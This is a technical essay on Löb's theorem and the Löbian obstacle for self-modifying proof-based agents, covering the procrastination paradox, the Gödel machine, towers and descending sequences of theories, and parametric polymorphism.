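Suppose cells 5,000 to 9,000 hold a text that looks like a proof of φ, where φ is "the new sorting routine is faster than the old one". A machine might want to establish any of three claims:

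- These cells hold these bits.
- These bits are a proof of φ.
- φ.

The system reads the cells and records their bits in an observation theorem. It then runs the proof checker to determine whether the bits are a proof of φ. If the check succeeds, the system can also prove the formula Proof(p, φ), where p is the number that the bits encode, because the check is a finite calculation. To prove φ itself, the system must repeat each inference in its own proof.

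Artemov (1999), in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, shows that for any particular p and φ, such a system proves

if Proof(p, φ), then φ

and he gives an algorithm for writing the proof. The algorithm starts by running the checker on p. If p is a proof of φ, the system replays it and gets φ, and the if-statement follows. If p is not a proof of φ, the system proves this by calculation, and an if-statement with a false condition is true.

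A system can therefore accept any proof it already has. To approve a successor whose proofs don't exist yet, it needs the general statement "for every p, if Proof(p, φ), then φ". Artemov's algorithm can't supply this statement because it needs a specific p to run the checker on. A system can prove a statement separately for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and still have no single finite proof that covers them all.

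The general statement is also a reflection principle. "For every p, if p is a proof of φ, then φ" means the same as "if φ has a proof, then φ", or "if □φ, then φ". In the online discussion *AI reflection problem*, one participant hoped to avoid the trouble with reflection by using the general statement, but another derived the reflection principle from it in three lines.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, makes the same distinction for agents. An agent can fairly easily accept a single judgement that a particular action is allowed. But an agent that builds a second agent, or rewrites itself, has to affirm in advance every such judgement its successor might make.

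Some caution about □φ is reasonable. Artemov's example is the system from the opening section that has PA's inconsistency as an axiom and so proves □(0 = 1). Adding "if □φ, then φ" as an axiom would let this system prove 0 = 1.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's formula G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite kind of formula, an H for which the system proves "H if and only if □H", is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, as a special case of a more general result.

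**Löb's theorem.** Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic, such as PA. If T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The logic text *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof with a joke argument known as Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

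Arithmetic is safe from this argument because it has no formula for "is true" that covers all its own sentences. It does have a formula for "is provable", and Löb's proof puts that in its place. The proof needs three facts about □, which here means provability in T:

- **P1:** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **P2:** T proves "if □(φ → ψ), then if □φ, then □ψ". Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and applying *modus ponens* gives a proof of ψ.
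- **P3:** T proves "if □φ, then □□φ". This is P1 again, but now as a theorem of T. Proving it for PA takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, which generalises Gödel's construction of G. For any formula with a gap for the code of a sentence, the lemma gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to the formula with S's own code in the gap. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

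| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → φ) | Half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | P1 on line 2 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → φ) | P2 on line 3 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | P2 on line 4 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | P3 |
| 7 | □S → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 9 | □S → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | P1 on line 10 |
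| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, true or false. The assumption is first used at line 8, and four lines later T has a proof of φ. So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself, which makes the assurance unnecessary.

If φ is 0 = 1, then "if □φ, then φ" amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which is T's statement of its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, it also proves 0 = 1, which is the second incompleteness theorem. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives contradictions in the same way from several standard logics of knowledge and belief, once agents can form self-referential sentences.

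### The suggester-verifier agent

To see what Löb's theorem does to an agent that acts on proofs, we need an agent simple enough to follow line by line. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe one with three parts:

- A *default policy*, which gives an action for every observation and may be as modest as "do nothing".
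- A *suggester*, which may be very clever but which the designers don't fully trust. Given an observation, it proposes an action together with a proof, in a theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default.
- A *verifier*, which checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

If T's theorems are true, this agent always does at least as well as its default, and a bad suggester can only make it miss chances to do better.

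Now suppose that one available action would replace the agent with a successor of the same design, whose verifier uses a theory T′. Let the parent's default be worth 0.50. The replacement fails 10% of the time, which leaves a utility of 0.20. Otherwise the successor sees either a red light (30%) or a green light (60%). Its own default would earn 0.60 after red and 0.55 after green. If the successor did nothing but follow its default, replacing the parent would be worth

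0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.53

This is more than 0.50, and the successor only departs from its default when it has a proof that doing so costs nothing. So the replacement is obviously fine. The parent's suggester has to turn this into a proof in T:

1. The value of the replacement is the average, over what may happen next, of the value of what the successor *actually* does.
2. If the successor always took its default, this average would be 0.53, which is at least 0.50.
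3. From the successor's code, for each observation, either it takes its default or there is a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good as its default.
4. Whatever T′ proves about this comparison is true.
5. So each of the successor's actions is at least as good as its default, the average is at least 0.53, and the replacement is at least as good as the parent's default.

Line 5 is the target theorem. Lines 1 and 2 depend on the environment, and line 3 depends on reading a program. Proving these three lines can be hard in practice, but there is no logical obstacle to it. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, adds that the parent must prove that its action installs the successor's program, or allow for the chance that it doesn't, as the 10% does here. He gives Botworld, a simulated world of robots, as an example of an environment where an agent that knew enough of the rules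 could prove such things.

Line 4 is a reflection principle. Written out, it says that T proves, for every formula φ(n) about a number n,

for all n: if □_T′ φ(n), then φ(n)

where n can code a pair of an observation and an action. The designers use the same principle when they argue that the original agent is safe, because they believe that T's theorems are true. For them it is a belief about T, held from outside. The parent needs it as a theorem.

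### With the axiom and without it

The natural choice is T′ = T, so that the agent keeps its theory while it improves other parts of itself. The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory T that has line 4 as an axiom about its own proofs. But by Löb's theorem, such a theory proves every φ(n), including 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that one of the system's theorems is that, for every observation, every action is at least as good as the successor's default. The verifier therefore approves any action the suggester proposes, as long as the suggester also finds the proof. The agent's safety then depends entirely on the suggester, the component the verifier was meant to guard against.

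Without the axiom, the argument stops at line 4 when T and T′ are both ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. The agent then keeps its default, although the replacement is plainly better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper.

The obstacle blocks the general argument, but not every possible proof. If the only possible observations are "red" and "green", the parent could run the successor's program on each and replay the two resulting proofs. This needs no reflection principle, because the parent has the proofs themselves. But a 64-bit observation has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, which is too many to run. Even if the parent could work out all of its successor's decisions in advance, it would already have done the work that the better successor was meant to do.

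*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, argues against accepting a very small risk in place of a proof, because the risks add up if each rewrite brings an independent one. At 0.1% per rewrite, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 rewrites is 63%. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk at each step. Commenters on the post doubted that real AI systems would resemble the paper's agents closely enough for the result to matter. Yudkowsky answered that the formalism is unrealistic, but that someone who can't solve the simple version is unlikely to solve the real one.

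### The procrastination paradox

The reflection principle for a sound T is true, but T can't prove it. An example involving a button suggests that the problem is more serious than one missing theorem.

An agent wants someone to press a certain button. It doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. Pressing is the default and is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. Let T have the reflection principle for its own proofs. Then the suggester can offer this proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing:

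1. At the next step, the agent will either press or wait.
2. If it presses, waiting now is worth 1.
3. If it waits, that is because its verifier has accepted a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. What T proves is true, so waiting is worth at least 1.
4. Either way, waiting is worth at least 1, which is what pressing is worth.

The verifier accepts this, so the agent waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and nobody ever presses the button. The theorem in line 4 is false. When the agent always waits, the rule for the value of waiting requires only that this value equal itself, so any number satisfies the rule, even though the real value is 0.

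The argument is short and natural, and it requires only that each agent rely on the reasoning of the next. An inconsistent theory would prove the same conclusion because it proves everything, but this argument doesn't use a contradiction, so a logic could be weak enough to stay consistent and still allow it. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the story caused trouble for two separate attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

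In this sense, self-trust can be harmful as well as unavailable. The agent acts on its proofs, and its actions determine whether those proofs are right. Adding an axiom about T's reliability changes which proofs exist, the new proofs change the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour makes a theorem false. If T only described a button that somebody else was going to press, adding a true statement about T's reliability would not affect whether the button was pressed.

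An agent that uses plain ZFC can't carry out line 3, so this argument for waiting fails. With no other proof to act on, the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A comment under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the argument is an induction with no base case. Each agent leaves the button to the next, and there is no last agent to press it. That seems right, and it suggests adding a deadline. Suppose the button stops working after step 10. An agent at step 10 gains nothing by waiting, so if its theory is sound, it presses the button. Every earlier agent can work this out by calculation, so they all wait and the button is pressed at step 10.

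A small penalty for delay also helps. If each step of waiting loses 1% of the value, line 2 gives only 0.99, which isn't enough to justify waiting. But neither remedy makes the reflection principle safe to add, because Löb's proof doesn't involve time or utility. A theory that has the principle for its own proofs is inconsistent whether or not there is a deadline. A machine also may not know its deadline, since Schmidhuber's model explicitly allows a lifetime of unknown length.

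### Two objections to the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that their results apply to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which they describe as a suggester-verifier agent that remains a Gödel machine by default. They make two objections.

A Gödel machine cannot certify a successor that uses the same axioms. To show that the successor will make only good rewrites, the machine would have to show that the target theorems the successor proves are true, which is line 4 again. The machine could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

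**The system can't prove a strict gain over a default that might be inconsistent.** Suppose utility runs from 0 to 100, a rewrite is worth 90, and continuing with the present software would realistically bring 60. Proving the target theorem requires proving that 90 is more than the value of continuing. But the present software acts on proofs in T, and T can't prove its own consistency. T therefore can't rule out that the searcher will find a contradiction, use it to "prove" a target theorem for some arbitrary rewrite, and happen to pick one worth 100. However unlikely that is, the system can't prove that 90 is better without ruling it out.

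Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, hardly helps, because the machine could then approve only rewrites that provably match the best outcome luck might bring. Nor can the machine discount this luck as very improbable. As a participant in *AI reflection problem* notes, the machine averages over possible states of the environment, not over whether mathematical statements are true. Its calculation therefore cannot include "T is consistent with probability 0.999999". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from these difficulties with proof and turns to agents that maximise expected utility.

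Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove *any* action strictly better than its default, which seems too strong. Schmidhuber's lever is a counterexample. Suppose there are 1,000 steps left, pressing the lever earns the maximum reward of 1 per step, and the present software must first spend at least 50 more steps on set-up. Switching now earns 1,000, minus any reward lost while switching. Continuing earns at most 950, even if the software's theory is inconsistent and its luck is perfect. The machine can prove this without assuming anything about T. Their objection applies where the present software could still reach the top score in time, which is true of most interesting problems but not all.

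The lever also shows that such successes may be very limited. The machine switches directly to the best strategy and never needs its proof searcher again, so the question of trusting a successor's proofs doesn't come up.

### Schmidhuber's side

Schmidhuber's paper predates these objections but answers a similar worry. In a list of frequently asked questions, he asks what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. He replies that this is "fully taken care of" because the proof for the first change already covers the later ones.

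Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is compatible with the objections. It describes what follows *if* the machine proves a target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the machine could prove one for a rewrite whose benefits depend on future proofs. "Fully taken care of" is correct in the sense that a sound machine won't make a destructive change, but it may avoid destructive changes by not changing at all.

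Schmidhuber's remark that humans can't do much without a proof either is less convincing here than it is for unprovable statements in general. He describes environments in which the machine can never prove a target theorem as pathological, but a successor with the same axioms and slightly better code is a very ordinary rewrite. A mathematician who trusts ZFC would approve it without much hesitation, so humans can do something here that the machine can't.

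*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that every agent that relies on its reasoning must believe that this reasoning is sound, and that the belief lies outside the logic, where Löb's theorem doesn't apply. This is a plausible account of mathematicians' confidence in their reasoning, but a Gödel machine acts only on theorems. A belief outside the logic affects the machine only if its designers write that belief into the rule for accepting rewrites, and they must then show that the new rule avoids the procrastination paradox.

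Schmidhuber may have a better defence in the kind of rewrite he expects. He writes that in many cases the machine will keep searching for proofs but speed up some subroutines, change the order in which it tries proofs, or divide its time differently between solver and searcher. A target theorem compares the new software with the old. If both would act on the same future proofs, any doubt about those proofs affects both sides of the inequality and may cancel.

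A participant in *AI reflection problem* grants that this avoids some of the difficulty, but finds the result lopsided. If a machine can show that a tidied-up copy of itself does exactly as well as the original, it can accept the copy as a replacement, at least under the relaxed target theorem. But if it considers building a second robot that runs the same program, it has to compare that with having no second robot. The program is then on only one side of the comparison, so the machine again has to show that the program's proofs can be trusted.

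### The same outputs, only faster

How far does the cancelling go? The most promising case is a rewrite that provably leaves the results unchanged. In the same discussion, participants credit the computer scientist Wei Dai with the proposal that the machine should prove only this:

for every φ: □_new φ if and only if □_old φ

Both sides of the statement are about provability, not the truth of φ, so it isn't a reflection principle. It is trivial if the two systems are identical. Milawa uses one half of it when it replaces its proof checker, and that half is enough for safety.

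Artemov explains how to prove such a statement in a useful form. Suppose the new checker has an extra rule that does in one line what used to take ten. The designer supplies a program g that replaces each use of the extra rule in a proof with the ten old lines. If the old system proves that g always works, then every proof the new checker accepts has a counterpart that the old checker would accept. The old system can prove this by induction on the length of the proof, without checking the new proofs individually. Artemov shows that extending a system in this way needs no assumptions beyond the system itself.

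The successor will also read inputs that its parent never received, and an observation theorem is not a theorem of the old axioms. The translation still works as long as the parent compares statements of the form "if O, then φ", where O stands for the observations.

So the machine can show that a faster checker is at least as reliable as its current one, but whether it can show that the faster checker is worth having depends on where the benefit comes from.

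If a solver sorts parcels and earns a reward for each, a routine that gives the same order in half the time earns more, and the proof of this doesn't mention provability. Making the proof searcher faster brings no reward directly. The gain comes from the rewrites it will find sooner. If it finds a rewrite at step 5 million instead of step 10 million, the machine has that rewrite for 5 million extra steps, which is a gain if the rewrite is good and a loss if it is bad. The rewrite will be good if the target theorem behind it is true, but the machine needs the reflection principle again to prove in advance that this will hold for rewrites nobody has found yet.

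This casts some doubt on Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove such a rewrite worthwhile if the solver also uses the subroutine, or if the machine already has information showing which rewrite it will reach sooner. In general, though, a machine that can't prove its future rewrites are good can't prove that getting them earlier is better.

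"Same outputs" is also much clearer for a checker than for a searcher. A checker takes a text and returns yes or no, so its speed doesn't affect its answers. A searcher runs proof techniques that read the clock and the current inputs. If the searcher runs twice as fast, the techniques read them at different moments and may produce different proofs.

A machine can't solve this problem by assuming that its theory T is consistent. Suppose it takes an action whenever T proves "if Con, then this action is good", where Con is the statement that T is consistent. This lets the machine reason with an assumption that T can't prove. But its successor would follow the same rule, so the parent would have to approve the successor's actions on the grounds that T proves "if Con, then good". To conclude that those actions are good, the parent would have to rely on the theorems of T plus Con, and the consistency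 of T doesn't imply the consistency of T plus Con. The parent always needs one more assumption than it has. In the words of the discussion, such a machine could replicate its theorem prover but not the decision rule that lets it do so.

If the goal is only to avoid losing, a rule that compares the successor with the current agent can do better. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes an agent X in a game that may never end. X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then neither can Y. X accepts an exact copy of itself because PA then only has to prove that if X can't lose within n steps, X can't lose within n steps. X also accepts some modified versions of itself and every program that PA proves can never lose.

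The argument that X itself never loses goes step by step:

- X can't lose in one step, because its designers built it that way.
- If what PA proves is true, then Y can't lose in one step either.
- X makes one move and hands over to Y, so X can't lose in two steps.
- Then Y can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on.

Our argument about X assumes at every round that PA is sound, but X never has to prove this. The drawback is that the rule covers only failures that happen at a definite step. Waiting to press the button is not a loss at any particular step, so the rule allows an agent to wait forever.

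None of these comparisons helps when the successor's theory is stronger. If the new system has even one axiom that the old one can't prove, the program g can translate a proof back only until it reaches the first line that uses that axiom, because the old system has no proof to replace it with.

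## Trusting a successor through a sequence of theories

The parent in the last section got stuck at line 4, where its theory T had to prove that the successor's theory T′ is right about the successor's choices. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove this when T′ is T, but it may be able to when T′ is weaker, so one way forward is to give each generation its own theory. We say that T *trusts* T′ for a class of statements if, for every formula φ(k) in that class, T proves "for all k, if □_T′ φ(k), then φ(k)".

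### A tower with seven rewrites in it

Fallenstein and Soares begin with the simplest arrangement, which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper:

- T₀ is ZFC.
- Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus, for every formula φ(k), the axiom "for all k: if □_Tₙ φ(k), then φ(k)".

So T₁ trusts T₀ for every statement, T₂ trusts T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the sets below it satisfy every axiom of ZFC. The existence of such a cardinal is the usual assumption for proving that ZFC is consistent.

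Suppose the parent from the last section, whose default was worth 0.50, has a verifier that uses T₇. The proposed successor uses T₆, and the replacement is worth at least 0.53 if T₆'s theorems about the successor's choices are true. Line 4 is now an axiom of T₇, so the proof succeeds and the parent makes the rewrite.

Now suppose the successor sees a green light, which makes its own default worth 0.55. Its suggester proposes a third agent, which would use T₅. This rewrite fails 5% of the time, leaving 0.20, and otherwise the third agent's default earns 0.60. The rewrite is therefore worth at least

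0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.58

provided that T₅ is right about the third agent's choices. That is an axiom of T₆, so the second rewrite goes through as well. The first agent never had to think about the third one. It relied on T₆ for every comparison its successor might make, and this was one of them.

After five more rewrites, the machine is down to T₀. It can still act on ZFC proofs about ordinary actions, but it can no longer use this argument to approve a successor that acts on proofs.

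The sequence can start at a much higher level. The number 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 bits to write down, and a machine making a billion rewrites per second would need 10⁹¹ seconds to use up that many levels. Fallenstein and Soares call the sequence unsatisfying, but running out of levels seems to be its least serious problem. A more practical one is that a machine can only trust theories lower in the sequence than its own. Two robots that both use T₇ can't rely on each other's proofs. A machine that has reached T₆ can't use this argument to restore its own T₇ backup unless it first changes the backup's theory to T₅.

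The tower can continue past the finite levels. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, define iterated reflection for ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite level, T_ω, contains the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that uses T_ω can wait until its first rewrite to choose its successor's level, such as T₇ or T₁₀₀₀, based on how many further rewrites it expects to need. Higher levels let it put off that choice for longer. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agent still reaches the lowest level after finitely many rewrites.

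The tower handles the button from the procrastination paradox correctly. The T₇ agent can prove that waiting is fine, because either the T₆ agent presses the button or T₆ proves that waiting is still fine, and T₇ trusts T₆. The next six agents reason the same way. The T₀ agent trusts no successor, so it presses the button at step 8. Every theorem proved along the way is true. An agent that started at level 10¹⁰⁰ could wait 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which its goal allows because it sets no deadline for pressing the button.

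### Full trust without a bottom

To get unlimited rewrites, we could number the theories the other way, so that each theory trusts the one *after* it:

Tₙ = PA + "if □_Tₙ₊₁ φ, then φ", for every φ

No theory in this sequence refers to itself, so it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem applies. But each theory's definition depends on the next theory, without end. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that such definitions still determine exactly one sequence, counting theories with the same theorems as the same.

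Let U be PA plus full trust in U itself. Setting every Tₙ equal to U satisfies the definition, so this is the only solution, and U is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The theories differed only in their numbering, since nothing in their axioms depended on n. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* describes a later attempt that used an infinite chain of truth predicates but led back to the same inconsistent sequence.

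Albert Visser found a way to make the axioms depend on n. In the version given in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), Tₙ includes full trust in Tₙ₊₁ only if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). Otherwise Tₙ is a basic theory of arithmetic. If ZF is consistent, the exception never applies, so every theory trusts the next one for every statement, and all of them are consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains a similar sequence.

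However, Visser's theories are not 1-consistent, so they prove false statements of the form "some number passes this test", including the statement that ZF is inconsistent. Roughly, if the exception never applied, the sequence would be the one with full trust and no exceptions, which is inconsistent. But each theory proves that the next one is consistent, so it also proves that the exception applies somewhere.

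This fails in the button problem because every agent proves that waiting is fine, so every agent waits. Their theories imply that at some generation the exception applies and an agent with only basic arithmetic has to press the button, but that generation never comes.

### Fallenstein's sequence

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps Visser's kind of exception but asks for much less trust. The note describes work with Paul Christiano at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Let clean(n) be the statement "n does not code a ZFC proof of 0 = 1". Then

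Tₙ = PA + "if clean(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

For any particular n, PA can decide by calculation whether n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so Tₙ proves clean(n) and therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

It isn't obvious that these theories are consistent themselves. Fallenstein's proof first imagines that ZFC is *in*consistent. Then there is a smallest number that is not clean. Suppose it were 3:

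| Theory | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| T₃ | PA, because the condition in its extra axiom is false |
| T₂ | PA + "PA is consistent" |
| T₁ | PA + "T₂ is consistent" |
| T₀ | PA + "T₁ is consistent" |

This is a finite tower, and ZFC proves that every such tower is consistent, whatever its height. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

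Suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction by calculation and would then prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before it. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove that by calculation, but T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ would be inconsistent.

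Since all the theories are consistent, each extra axiom is true. The other axioms of Tₙ come from PA, so the theories are also sound, unlike Visser's.

ZFC is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Fallenstein notes that clean(n) could instead refer to contradictions in T₀ itself. The proof then needs only the consistency of PA, of PA + "PA is consistent", and so on, which is a weaker assumption than the consistency of ZFC.

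### Which goals the sequence covers

Consistency is a weak form of trust, but it is enough for statements of the form

for all l: ψ(k, l)

where ψ(k, l) is a test that a program can carry out. As the opening section explained, a consistent system never proves a false statement of this kind. Tₙ can carry out the argument for this itself, and it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it trusts Tₙ₊₁ for every statement of this form.

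"The machine never destroys the world" has the right form if the world is computable. Let k be an action and ψ(k, l) be "after action k, the world still exists at step l". An agent that uses Tₙ can then approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, which can approve one that uses Tₙ₊₂, and so on indefinitely. The agents can also take later inputs into account, because "if O, then for all l: ψ(k, l)" has the same form when O is a finite list of observations.

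The theories get weaker with each generation. Tₙ proves everything Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ can't prove. They can keep getting weaker forever because they never fall below PA, much as 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... never reaches 0. The loss seems slight. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*. Fallenstein points out that this ordinal must stay constant from some generation on, since ordinals can't decrease forever. Fallenstein conjectured that it equals PA's ordinal for the whole sequence, but hadn't checked.

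Most agents have a utility function to maximise instead of a single disaster to avoid. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounted utility can be put into the required form. Let u(a, t) be the expected reward at step t after action a, always between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be the weight of step t, where the weights have a finite sum. The agent must prove that action a is at least as good as the default d:

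Σ γₜ · u(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · u(d, t), summed over all t

Both sides are infinite sums, so no finite calculation can test this directly. The solution is to stop both sums early, while giving a the benefit of every doubt. The inequality holds exactly if, for all M and N,

Σ_{t≤M} γₜ · u(a, t) + Σ_{t>M} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤N} γₜ · u(d, t)

The left side gives the action its real rewards up to step M and the maximum reward afterwards. The right side gives the default its real rewards up to step N and nothing afterwards. The remaining infinite sum involves only the weights, so it equals the total weight minus the weights up to step M. If the rewards, the weights and the total weight are all computable fractions, a program can run this test for any M and N.

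For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting at step 0, and the action earns 0.3 at every step while the default earns 0.4. The claim that the action is at least as good is then false. Over the first four steps, the action earns 0.3 × 15/16 = 0.28125 and the default earns 0.4 × 15/16 = 0.375. Even with the maximum reward at every later step, the action's total would reach only 0.34375. The test therefore fails at M = N = 3, and a theory that proved the false claim would contradict this calculation.

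The trick works for ≥ but not for >. One sum is strictly greater than another only if *some* M and N show a gap, and a statement of that form is not one the trick can handle. So if a successor proves that a rewrite brings a strict gain, its parent can conclude only that the rewrite does no harm. Schmidhuber's original target theorem uses >, but a designer can avoid the problem by requiring a fixed margin, such as "at least 0.001 better than the default", which has the right form.

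The sequence doesn't support claims that something will *eventually* happen, such as "the new search routine will return an answer". This limit also protects it from the procrastination paradox. An agent that considers leaving the button for its successor to press would need to trust the successor's proof that somebody will eventually press it. It can't, so it presses the button at once unless it has another proof that waiting is fine. A designer who wants something done can set a deadline, such as step 1,000, because a program can test whether it happened by then.

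### What the results on descending sequences forbid

Logicians had studied such sequences long before anyone used them for self-modifying machines. Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found the answer, which Łełyk and Walsh state in two halves:

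- There is such a sequence, and its theories can all be sound extensions of PA.
- There is no such sequence for which PA proves, in a single theorem, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

Fallenstein's sequence is an example of the first half. The second half doesn't apply to it because PA proves each of clean(0), clean(1), clean(2) and so on, but not that clean(n) holds for all n. Proving that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

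Pakhomov and Walsh give a short proof of the second half. Suppose PA proved such a single theorem about some sequence. Let S be a basic theory of arithmetic plus the claim that a sequence like this exists and begins with a consistent theory. We reason in S. The first theory, T₀, contains arithmetic, so it also proves the single theorem, and it proves that T₁ is consistent. So T₀ proves that the sequence starting at T₁ is another sequence of the same kind. T₀ therefore proves everything S assumes, and since T₀ is consistent, so is S. This argument proves S's consistency within S, so S is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem, and no such sequence exists.

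No agent in Fallenstein's chain can prove that every later agent will be able to approve its successor. To do so, it would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, and from this it could derive the consistency of its own theory. It can prove that its successor's rewrites will be safe, but not that rewriting will always be able to continue. If much of the value of a rewrite comes from an endless series of later improvements, the agent can't count on that value.

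Could a sequence have more trust than Fallenstein's and still be free of Visser's false theorems? Pakhomov and Walsh find the exact limit for sequences that a program can list:

| Form of statement | Example | Can each theory trust the next? |
|---|---|---|
| For all l | The machine never overheats | Yes |
| For all k, there is an l | Every request eventually gets an answer | Yes |
| For all k, there is an l such that for all m | Every fault eventually gets fixed for good | No, if the first theory is right about such statements |

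The sequence for the second row uses theories that all make the same false assumption: a certain fragment of PA has a proof, with code p, of a false statement of the form "some number passes this test". The n-th theory also assumes that p − n levels of trust are available. For any given n, each theory can verify that none of the proofs with codes up to n is the assumed one, so it proves that p is greater than n and that at least one level is left. The sequence therefore never runs out of levels.

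These theories contain a false claim about p, but Pakhomov and Walsh show that they prove no false statement in either of the first two forms. A designer would have to make sure that the target theorem always has one of those forms.

The trusted statements now include "Somebody will eventually press the button", so the agents can again make the procrastination argument. But they can't all wait, because each would then have accepted a proof of a false statement in the second form, and these theories have no such proofs. To show that a level remains, the n-th agent has to deal with every proof up to n, so the proofs it needs get longer and harder to find. If every agent must decide within a known time limit, the suggester in some generation will fail to find the proof in time, and that agent will press the button. The guarantee is correct, but it is of little use without a deadline because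 this could take extremely long.

The argument for the third row again drops the first theory, but this time it doesn't require a single theorem about the whole sequence. A theory that is right about statements in the third form can't contradict any truth in the second form, including the fact that every theory in the sequence has a proof that it can trust the next.

Łełyk and Walsh show that more complicated sequences can sometimes get past this limit, depending on how a formula encodes the sequence. But no program can list these sequences, so a machine couldn't work out its successor's axioms in the usual way.

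### Parametric polymorphism

All these methods change the theory at each rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also propose a method that keeps one theory and puts the countdown inside it. They call it *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming technique of writing one piece of code that works for every type of data. Model polymorphism in the theorem prover HOL4 develops the same idea.

One way to set it up is to add a new symbol κ to PA. It stands for a natural number, but no axiom gives its value, so whatever the theory proves about κ must hold for every number. Call the theory P. For each formula φ, it has the axiom

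if κ > 0 and □_P φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

P refers to its own proofs, but Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent. The theorem needs the unconditional "if □_P φ, then φ", which P does not prove because nothing in P rules out that κ is 0. The axioms are true when κ is 0, because the condition κ > 0 fails. If they are true when κ is 6, then everything P proves is true when κ is 6, which makes the axioms true when κ is 7. By induction, they are true for every value of κ.

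Now let an agent take an action only if P proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose it wants to hand over to a successor with the same theory and the same rule:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the agent checks directly that the handover is safe for one step.
3. The successor will act only on a proof in P that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
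4. One step and κ − 1 steps make κ steps, so the handover is safe for κ steps.

If the successor has a default action, the agent must show separately that this action is safe. The successor can then approve its own successor with the same proof, and so on forever. Since the proof holds for every κ, the machine is safe for any number of steps.

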